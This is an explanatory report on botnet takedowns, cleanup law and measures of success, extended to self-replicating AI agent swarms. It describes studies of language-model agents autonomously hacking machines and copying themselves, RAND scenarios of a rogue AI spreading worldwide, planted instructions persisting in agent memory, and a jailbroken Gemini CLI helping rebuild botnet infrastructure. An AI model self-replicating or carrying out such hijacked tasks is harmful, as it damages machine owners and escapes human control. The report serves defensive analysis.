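Another objection is that the Hugging Face incident happened during a hacking test with the models' safety filters switched off, as Sabin points out. Vishal Misra, a computing professor quoted by Ortutay, argues that the agents did what they had been trained to do and that the isolation around them was extremely lax. These points give reason to doubt that the agents had aims of their own, but they are less reassuring about the damage, because a swarm pursuing a badly chosen goal could be as hard to remove as one with a hostile goal.

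### How much hardware a swarm would need

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, raises the objection most relevant to takedowns. An ordinary botnet costs its controller little to run, while a swarm of agents needs models and computing power. An attacker who uses an open model avoids a provider's control but still has to pay for the computers. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

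A model has to fit into the memory of the machine that runs it. As a rough guide,

memory for the model's files = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

where the parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes each, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes (GB), and one with 122 billion needs 244 GB, plus some working memory. Storing the numbers less precisely reduces this, usually at some cost in quality.

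*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) tested open models of both these sizes. Each had to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and install a working copy of a model there. The larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts, depending on the test. The smaller and newer Qwen3.6-27B reached 33% on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. The hardware needed for a given level of skill therefore seems to be falling.

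Guan and colleagues' worm also needed one GPU with 80 GB of memory. Such cards cost roughly $25,000 to $40,000 each. They are common in data centres, but home computers, routers and cameras do not contain them. Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue and typical prices that the company shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them with enough memory.

A machine without such a GPU can still join the attack by sending its queries to one that has it. The worm tests allow a rough estimate of how many machines each GPU could support. Each run had capacity for about ten queries at once and ended with about 20 infected machines, or two machines per query. An A100 handled about three queries at once and a newer card about six, so they could support around six and twelve machines respectively. For three million devices, about as many as the four DDoS botnets of March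 2026 had, the swarm would need

3,000,000 / 12 = 250,000 newer GPUs

or 500,000 A100s. That is between about 1% and 3% of the estimated number shipped.

The estimate is crude, because infected machines could wait their turn and spread more slowly. A device also doesn't need a model once its only job is to flood a website with traffic. Hardware therefore limits how many machines can carry out tailored attacks at the same time more than it limits the total number infected.

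Lee is right that a swarm needs something scarce, but the attacker does not always have to pay for it. Guan and colleagues' worm is designed to run on its victims' GPUs, so a new infection costs the attacker nothing. The owners of those GPUs then control the resource the swarm needs. They have more reason to notice misuse than the owner of a hijacked camera, since the chips are expensive and a stranger's work slows down their own.

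### Who could still cut it off

The owners of infected computers have the most direct control, because they can disconnect a machine, fix its vulnerabilities and change its passwords. Cleaning alone would not be enough against Guan and colleagues' worm, because copies elsewhere could infect the machine again, and they share any passwords they find. Owners who divide a network into sections and authenticate every connection would also leave each copy with fewer targets. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also concludes that these older measures still block the worm's routes.

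Defenders should isolate machines with GPUs first. Isolating one also cuts off the infected machines that rely on it, at least until they find another. Many of these GPUs are in data centres, where the operator can disconnect a group of machines or cut their power without knowing who released the worm. This also stops lawful customers' work, so an operator who can identify the infected machines should isolate only those.

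An infected camera has to exchange messages with a GPU somewhere, and a network provider may be able to block that traffic or warn the camera's owner, as internet providers did for Kelihos victims. The laboratory worm was easy to recognise on a network, but Guan and colleagues warn that a later one could imitate normal traffic. Copies with their own GPU can keep running without connecting to another machine.

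Going after payments can work against only some attackers. Police may be able to trace the payment when someone rents GPUs, but an attacker who uses stolen computers makes no such payment. A criminal who wants to profit still has to collect the money, but a swarm of agents without a controller might not be seeking any.

Methods that target a botnet's orders give defenders the fewest options against this worm. It does not depend on a domain name that a court could seize, and defenders could not count on its model to obey a stop instruction. Its copies do share information about targets and passwords, much as older bots shared peer lists. Nobody defended the test network, so it is unknown whether defenders could corrupt that information.

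### Shutting down the internet

If a swarm spread beyond the reach of these measures, governments might consider more drastic ones. Vermeer (2025) examined three for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. Vermeer assumes an AI that has spread around the world and threatens the survival of the government or of humanity, a far worse emergency than any botnet so far, and considers only global measures that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

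One option is to shut down the global internet so that the AI cannot spread or coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways of doing this and finds serious problems with each:

| What the government would disable | What it would have to control | Why the AI might continue |
|---|---|---|
| The routes between large networks | Nearly all the largest network companies, most of them probably outside the United States | It could set up routes through smaller or private networks |
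| The top level of the domain name system | 12 organisations, nine of them American | Stored copies would keep names working for about a day, and the AI could use numerical addresses |
| Physical connections | More than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables | Satellites and private links would remain |

Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, but some would still get through. Hospitals, banks, power companies and armed forces would lose a system they depend on.

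Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet. A shutdown could even help a worm like Guan and colleagues' in places, because a copy with its own GPU could keep spreading inside a company's network while the company was unable to download repairs.

Vermeer's second option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, where they would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. One explosion would strongly affect about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings would weaken the pulse, and nobody can know in advance how many computers it would destroy. The pulse would probably badly damage power grids, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

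The third option is to release defensive software that spreads by itself, either to use up the computing power the AI needs or to find the AI and delete it. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes the worm study and then suggests something similar, comparing such agents to white blood cells. Vermeer considers the idea speculative and warns that people could lose control of the defensive software too. Releasing it would also raise, on a much larger scale, the legal problem that kept Kaspersky Lab from sending a removal update to the Kelihos bots.

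Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that governments should focus on prevention and advance planning. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as dividing networks and cutting power to data centres. These look more useful against a worm, because they can remove its computing power without disconnecting everyone else.

### What RAND's exercise found missing

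Local measures work only if someone knows which machines to isolate and can reach the people who run them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four RAND exercises that tested how a US government might cope. The participants played the president's senior security advisers. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest.

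In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the advisers learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading worldwide. The scenario assumes that spread, so the exercise is evidence about readiness, not about whether such an attack is possible.

Participants first wanted to know who was behind the attack. If it was China, they thought the United States should prepare for a military confrontation, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to contain it. They could not do both, so they looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, including protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. The Conficker Working Group had similarly been able to block domain names without knowing who controlled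 the botnet.

They lacked the means to carry out such steps precisely. They had no list of the most vulnerable systems, no established way to shut down only those systems, and no arrangement with the many companies that make and run them. They also had no response plan and no way to attack the rogue agents. One group pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would use to coordinate.

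## Cleaning up and judging whether a takedown lasted

After every botnet takedown, defenders have to reach the owners of machines they do not control, which is a milder form of the problem in RAND's exercise. Cutting the C2 channel stops new orders, but the malware stays on the infected machines until someone finds and cleans them.

### Why the machines stay infected

A bot that reaches a sinkhole instead of its controller gets no orders, but it keeps running and checking for them. The infected machine's owner may have less reason to notice the bot because the spam or theft has stopped. If the controller finds another route to the bot, or the defenders let the registration of a sinkholed domain name lapse, the spam or theft can resume the same day.

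Other criminals can use the machine too, because the weakness that let the first malware in is often still there. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found signs of this when they compared two sinkholes over six weeks at the end of 2014. Of the 1.9 million IP addresses that contacted the GameOver Zeus sinkhole, about 284,000, or 15%, had also contacted Conficker's. IP addresses change over time, which distorts this comparison, but a day-by-day count still gave a 6% overlap. That is high, since each botnet had infected only a small percentage of broadband customers.

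Some malware also obstructs its own removal. Conficker turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs and blocked security websites, so automatic tools often could not remove it.

### Conficker's long decline

Conficker gives the clearest view of clean-up because its controllers abandoned it, leaving the number of infected machines to depend mostly on how fast people repaired or replaced their computers. About two years after defenders began blocking its domain names, SecurityWeek put the number at roughly two million. Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million after six years. Bambenek (2015), in *Takedowns*, reported about 600,000, and an estimate for 2019 was still around 500,000. Because the counting methods differed, these figures show the trend better than the exact rate of decline.

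For a more careful measurement, Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole's records for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. They counted addresses by the hour to avoid the kind of overcounting seen with Torpig. In each country infections rose, levelled off and then fell by a roughly constant percentage:

bots(t) = H × e^(−γt)

where H is the number of bots at the peak, t is the number of weeks since then, and γ is the weekly rate of decline. In the median country γ was 0.009, which gives a yearly decline of

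1 − e^(−0.009 × 52) ≈ 37%

At that rate, a botnet shrinks by half in about 18 months and by 90% in almost five years. Yearly declines ranged from 23% in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest.

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to speed up cleanup. The centres collected sinkhole data, passed it to internet providers and helped customers clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in these countries. Because there were so few of these countries, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but it should have detected a large one.

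Organisers in Germany and the Netherlands said they had sent the Conficker data to internet providers. The providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous and because contacting customers costs money. The overlap with GameOver Zeus suggests ignoring the data was a mistake. The Conficker Working Group called the clean-up its greatest failure, but said the goal may have been unrealistic.

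### Warrants to remove malware

Warnings to owners had seemed to work better with Coreflood. Edgar (2024), in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, writes that they cut the number of infected US machines from almost 800,000 to under 100,000. The authorities reported a similar drop in daily contacts at the time, so these figures may count contacts instead of machines. The stop command probably contributed to the drop as well. Edgar takes the remaining infections as evidence of the limits of voluntary clean-up.

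The FBI has since deleted malware from private computers itself, using warrants under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. The US Constitution generally requires a warrant for a search or seizure. To get one, the government must show probable cause, a standard the Supreme Court has declined to express as a percentage (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

Until 2016 a judge could normally authorise a search only within the judge's own district. The amended rule, which the FBI used against Kelihos, lets a judge authorise searches of computers anywhere in the country if someone has damaged them without permission and they are in five or more districts. The U.S. Department of Justice has told a court that the drafters wrote this part of the rule with botnets in mind. The department treats the malware as property used in a crime, so it considers that agents may seize and delete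 it.

In 2021 the FBI used such a warrant to delete hackers' tools from Microsoft Exchange email servers whose owners had not installed a security update. In early 2024 it disclosed an operation against a botnet of old Cisco and Netgear routers that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, used to hide its activity. Agents used the botnet's functions to find infected routers in the United States and make the malware delete itself. The court let them wait up to 60 days before telling the owners. The operation did not clean infected routers in other countries.

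The latest case is Gootloader, malware that criminals spread through hacked websites and used to sell ransomware groups access to victims' computers. The authorities removed it from more than 100 servers with court authorisation, but it had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (12 November 2026). The department mentions warrants but not Rule 41. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, is working with internet providers to find infected systems and help notify the victims.

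### Objections to remote removal

Edgar thinks these operations have done good, apparently without harmful side effects, but objects to their legal basis. A search warrant is meant for investigating crime, whereas these warrants let the government repair the computers of people who are not suspected of one. A single magistrate hears only the prosecutors' side and does not have to ask whether the operation could go wrong. Edgar also fears that a future government could widen the rule to delete other software it considers illegal, such as encryption or file-sharing programs. Scott Shackelford, a law professor at Indiana University, told CyberScoop that the FBI could use this authority to enter computers at will.

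Notifying victims is also contentious. In 2023 the FBI sent computers in the Qakbot botnet a file that cut them off from their controllers. Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely* quotes a report in which an unnamed FBI source said that victims would not be told. But in its warrant application, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) planned to collect enough information to notify them. A court could settle such conflicts by requiring a report afterwards.

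Edgar proposes a law specifically for botnet cleanups. It would cover only hijacked devices, forbid government agents to copy other data or interfere with normal use, and let judges consult independent technical experts. The government would have to report mistakes and whether the operation worked. This seems better than relying on Rule 41, since it would keep a useful power and make its results easier to check.

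Some safeguards are already in use. When the FBI changed settings on private routers to shut out Russian spies, it first tested the change on the affected models, and owners could undo it with a factory reset, according to iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*. Canada's intelligence service took a different legal route, using a warrant under its powers to reduce security threats to disconnect servers, routers and household devices from two foreign-run botnets. The Hacker News' *Canada’s Spy Agency Used First-of-Its-Kind Warrant to Clean Botnet-Infected Devices* (2026) reports that the court published its ruling in June.

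### Cleaning up a hijacked agent

A hijacked agent may have no malware to remove. Cleanup instead means removing the attacker's instructions, revoking the agent's access, and fixing the weakness that let the text take effect, and different people control each of these steps.

| What needs attention | Who can act | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions in memory, settings or skills | The agent operator, or the vendor if it stores them on its own servers | Copies in shared documents or in other agents |
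| Passwords, access keys and permissions | The service that issued them, usually at the operator's request | Data the attacker has already taken |
| The weakness in the agent's software | The software vendor, and the operator who installs the update | Old versions that nobody updates |
| Any ordinary malware the agent installed | The owner of the computer | Other computers it has reached |

The AgentWorm tests showed that restarting the agent does not remove planted text. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* describes something similar: Google's Gemini command-line agent reloads its memory file at the start of each session. The agent's own user had written the harmful instructions, but a stranger's text would also persist if it reached such a file.

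The operator should pause the agent during the clean-up, because a running agent could read the planted text again or pass it on. Withdrawing the agent's credentials limits the damage even if someone overlooks a planted instruction. The operator should issue new credentials only once the agent is clean, or the attacker may obtain those as well.

Operators will find it hard to tell whether they have removed every planted instruction. An antivirus program can compare a file with known malware, but one of these instructions may look like a note the user wanted the agent to keep. Deleting the agent's whole memory is safer, though the operator loses months of legitimate notes. Restoring a dated backup from before the hijacking would save some of those notes, if the operator knows when the agent was hijacked.

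Vendors of agent software may be a chokepoint here, because a few companies and projects write the agents that very many people use. A vendor can change how all its agents treat outside text with one update. For example, it could make a protection like the sandbox that stopped AgentWorm the default. A vendor that stores users' memories on its own servers could also search them for a known planted instruction, which no single operator could do for everyone.

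Microsoft has long been in a similar position with Windows, whose automatic updates include a tool that removes common malware. But in January 2009, a few months after Microsoft issued a patch for the flaw that Conficker mainly used to spread, a third of Windows machines still lacked it. Agent vendors could face the same delay, particularly with open-source agents that people have modified and run themselves. Searching agents' private memories would also intrude on users whose agents have nothing wrong with them. Attackers can target the update system itself, as the false release of Cline showed.

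### Four measures of success

The number of machines still reporting to a sinkhole is the easiest thing to measure after a takedown. That number falls when owners clean their computers, but also when the controller regains control of them, as happened with Torpig. Defenders therefore need separate evidence about whether the botnet is still active.

A second measure is the time from the takedown until the controller is again giving orders that bots obey. The controller may regain the old machines or infect new ones. If the controller infects new ones, the old machines' owners are better off, but the public may face just as many attacks.

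Harm matters more to victims than either of these. For attacks that defenders can count, a simple estimate is

harm avoided = (daily harm before − daily harm after) × days

This overstates the benefit if the criminals' customers move to another botnet. The last measure is the cost to each side. A takedown that costs defenders far more than it costs the controller may still be worthwhile, but defenders will struggle to repeat it.

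### Kelihos.B and the price of a new botnet

The Kelihos.B takedown of March 2012 did well by the first measure, with more than 116,000 bots connecting to the sinkhole. But a very similar network replaced it in less than a day, according to Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013).

The defenders had left alone the system that spread the malware. In *Taking Down Botnets*, Dittrich (2015) estimates that the controllers rebuilt the network in hours for $10,000 or less, and that the engineers' time may have been worth about a hundred times as much, or up to $1 million. Both figures are rough, but the gap between them is large enough that it would remain even if they were off by a good deal.

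Kelihos could be rebuilt so cheaply because its controller could buy new bots. The FBI agent Peterson found that the controller paid ten to twenty affiliates for every thousand computers they infected. If $10,000 replaced all 116,000 bots, each cost about nine cents.

He could also earn the $10,000 back quickly. Nextgov's *Feds make arrest in decade-long botnet probe* (2017) reports that sending a million advertising emails through Kelihos cost $200, so 50 million emails would have covered it. The botnet sent hundreds of millions of fraudulent emails a year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Dismantle Kelihos Botnet*.

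### Kelihos after the arrest and Emotet after the removal

The April 2017 operation against Kelihos, which came with the arrest of Peter Levashov, had a better result, as no new version of the botnet is known to have followed. Levashov later pleaded guilty.

The arrest probably made much of the difference. According to Peterson's affidavit, US prosecutors charged Levashov in 2009 with running an earlier botnet, Storm, but dropped the complaint in 2014 because they could not detain him. Kelihos appeared in 2010, while he was free. But the 2017 operation also took over the backup domains, so the result can't be attributed to the arrest alone.

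Emotet shows that a botnet may return even after a thorough clean-up. Police uninstalled it from roughly a million computers in April 2021. That November, almost ten months after police had captured Emotet's servers, another criminal botnet called TrickBot began installing new copies of it on computers TrickBot already controlled.

The controllers could start again on someone else's machines, so they did not need the ones police had cleaned. The police file also left in place the programs that Emotet had installed for other criminals, including TrickBot. Still, ten months is a much longer interruption than a day, and Emotet's victims were free of at least one infection.

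### Operation Endgame

Since 2024, police in many countries have tried to disrupt this trade in infections through a series of actions called Operation Endgame. They target the programs that first give criminals access to a computer, including those that install ransomware or steal passwords. This addresses the main criticism of the Kelihos.B takedown, which was that it left the supply of new bots intact.

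The operation has been large. In May 2025 police took down more than 300 servers and obtained arrest warrants for 20 people (Eurojust, *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants*, 2025). That November they disrupted another 1,025 servers and arrested one suspected operator (Infosecurity Magazine, *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks*). In June 2026 police and companies acted against 326 servers and 142 domains (Shadowserver, *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report*). The latest action, that November, took 235 servers and 257 domains and cleaned 681 infected websites (Otto, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, 2026).

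These four actions add up to almost 1,900 servers, but that total measures police activity and doesn't show how long the criminals were out of business. Investigators targeted StealC, a password-stealing program, in June 2026 and again in November, when they found another 102 StealC servers to dismantle. Some may have been new and others may have escaped the first action, so the number doesn't show how quickly StealC recovered. The Dutch police's *Operation Endgame* had already described the June action as taking StealC offline "again". DanaBot, an earlier target, has also resurfaced, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*.

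Endgame also has benefits that aren't measured by counting surviving botnets. The servers seized in November held login details stolen from 6.4 million people, who can now check whether they are affected and change their passwords. Changing them makes the stolen data less valuable, even if StealC returns a third time.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Much better measurements exist for Aisuru, one of the four DDoS botnets that authorities disrupted on 19 March 2026. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* reports that the company had been recording the botnet's orders since February and saw an average of 1,559 attack commands a day before the takedown. The number fell to zero on the day of the seizure.

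Bitsight next saw commands on 15 April, 27 days later. The controllers had tried to set up more than 120 new server addresses in the week after the seizure, so they may have been back sooner, because the researchers had lost sight of the botnet too. From then on they recorded an average of 521 commands a day, with several interruptions. Over 60 days the difference comes to

(1,559 − 521) × 60 ≈ 62,000 fewer attack commands

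The estimate assumes that Aisuru would otherwise have continued at its earlier average. This may overstate the takedown's effect, since the number had already dropped to 686 just before the seizure. The estimate also leaves out any customers who went elsewhere. But Aisuru had still not regained its earlier level three months later, so the takedown was clearly more than a brief disruption.

Kimwolf, a related botnet and another target that day, looks harder to keep offline. Researchers cited in TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices* said defenders had taken down some of its domains several times by December 2025, and it had come back stronger each time. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026) reports that an internet company cut off traffic to more than 550 servers used by the two botnets over four months. Canadian police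 arrested Kimwolf's alleged operator in May, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

The arrest did not end Kimwolf either. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* describes a version that finds its servers through a public blockchain, where no registrar can transfer the name. That version was already active in February, before the seizure, so it was not built in response. Researchers do not know whether the same people made it. If others did, the software or the idea has spread, and arresting one controller would not be enough.

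It is too early to judge the Sality operation of August 2026. The Department of Justice announced no arrests and gave no count of infected computers. Shadowserver is again helping to notify victims.

### Are takedowns worth doing?

Critics have long argued that botnet takedowns produce publicity more reliably than results. Brian Foster of the security company Damballa complained in 2013 that companies carrying out takedowns missed backup channels and failed to get anyone arrested. Another Damballa employee, writing on CircleID, called the repeated operations against Kelihos a delaying tactic and argued that only removing the criminals at the top would end the botnet.

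Takedowns can also hurt bystanders. After Mariposa's operator regained control of the botnet, he used more than a million computers to attack Defence Intelligence, one of the companies opposing him. Dittrich recounts that the attack also cut off a university and several government agencies that shared the company's internet provider. Bambenek describes how Microsoft took over the domains of No-IP, a service with many lawful customers, and caused large outages because Microsoft could not handle the traffic.

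Microsoft's Richard Boscovich conceded that takedowns might not have reduced the number of botnets, but he defended them by pointing to the computers that partners had cleaned and the working relationships that investigators had formed. FireEye, which had taken part in five takedowns, said that spam had fallen permanently after the 2008 closure of McColo, a company that hosted several botnets' servers. Damballa, Microsoft and FireEye all had commercial reasons to promote their own approach.

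Independent measurements mostly show short effects. *Marked for Disruption (2021)* cites a study of internet providers that hosted spammers, in which most takedowns had little effect after six weeks. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied police seizures of websites that sell DDoS attacks, a related business. More than half of the sites seized in December 2022 returned, typically within a day, and all of those seized the following May returned, typically within two days. The seizures reduced attacks worldwide for about six weeks at most.

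But the returning sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors, and the first seizures cut the number of attacks by 20% to 40% while the effect lasted. Some operators left the business. Vu and colleagues also recall a cheaper approach. British police spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning that such attacks are illegal, and attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while those on other countries kept rising.

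A brief takedown can be worth its cost if the botnet does enough harm. Gootloader has cost its known US victims about $28.8 million since 2018, or more than $3 million a year. At that rate, a $1 million operation would pay for itself if it stopped Gootloader for about four months, provided the ransomware groups using it did not buy access from someone else. Few botnets have loss figures this good, and defenders seldom publish what they spend.

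Bambenek prefers arrests to takedowns, and the later Kelihos case supports that preference. But waiting for an arrest can harm more victims. Bambenek thinks defenders could have disrupted the CryptoLocker ransomware around October 2013, two months after it appeared. They held off, partly so that victims could still recover their files and partly to protect the GameOver Zeus investigation. More people lost access to their files in the meantime, and the suspect in that case was never caught.

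Even the result of that operation is open to dispute. Bambenek counts GameOver Zeus as dead, while Asghari and colleagues, writing the same year, called the effort to sinkhole it a tug of war. Takedowns seem worth doing against botnets that cause serious daily harm, if defenders also work to cut the supply of new infections and plan for the controller's return.

### How long a botnet run by Gemini took to reconnect

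If rebuilding a botnet takes less work with AI, controllers will recover from takedowns more easily. The controller who used Gemini provides a partial test, because he moved his eight bots, all in one dental clinic, to a new server. Gemini got the server running in six minutes, but the clinic's computers took two hours and forty minutes to reconnect. Trend Micro's July 2026 report described the botnet migration as completed in six minutes, which counts only the server setup.

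| Time on 23 March 2026 (UTC) | What happened | Minutes since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 12:42 | The controller told Gemini to begin | – |
| 12:48 | The new server was running | 6 |
| 14:20 | The controller returned from a break, and Gemini reported that no bots had connected | 92 |
| 15:12 | Gemini found that the old server was still receiving some of the traffic | 52 |
| 15:22 | The controller had shut down the old server, and all the bots were back | 10 |

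The controller was away for more than half of the 160 minutes. The infected computers checked for orders every few seconds, so the time between checks does not explain the delay. Trend Micro's timeline shows 62 minutes between the controller's return and the reconnection. The ten minutes it gives for debugging cover only the last step.

The controller was also not recovering from a takedown. He had planned the move because security software had begun to block his old connections, and he had Gemini write a guide to it beforehand. He still had his old server and was still receiving the bots' traffic. If the authorities had taken both his server and the address the bots used, a new server would have had no bots to command. If they had taken only the server, the conflict that delayed him would not have arisen, and he might have recovered sooner. Trend Micro therefore advises defenders to block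 a botnet's connections as well as remove its server, and to watch for attempts to reconnect.

Gemini saved the controller skilled work. Trend Micro attributes all the coding and 90% of the troubleshooting to it, and thinks an experienced programmer could have written the same code within a day. A controller without that experience would have had to hire someone. But Trend Micro doesn't say how much this controller spent, and there is no similar move without AI to compare this one with.

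Controllers could rebuild quickly even before language models could help. In 2012, the Kelihos controllers replaced a far larger botnet within about a day. They mainly needed newly infected computers, which a new server does not provide. The controller in the Gemini case sought these too, asking Gemini for a program that would spread through a network by itself. Gemini refused, and he moved on to other tasks.
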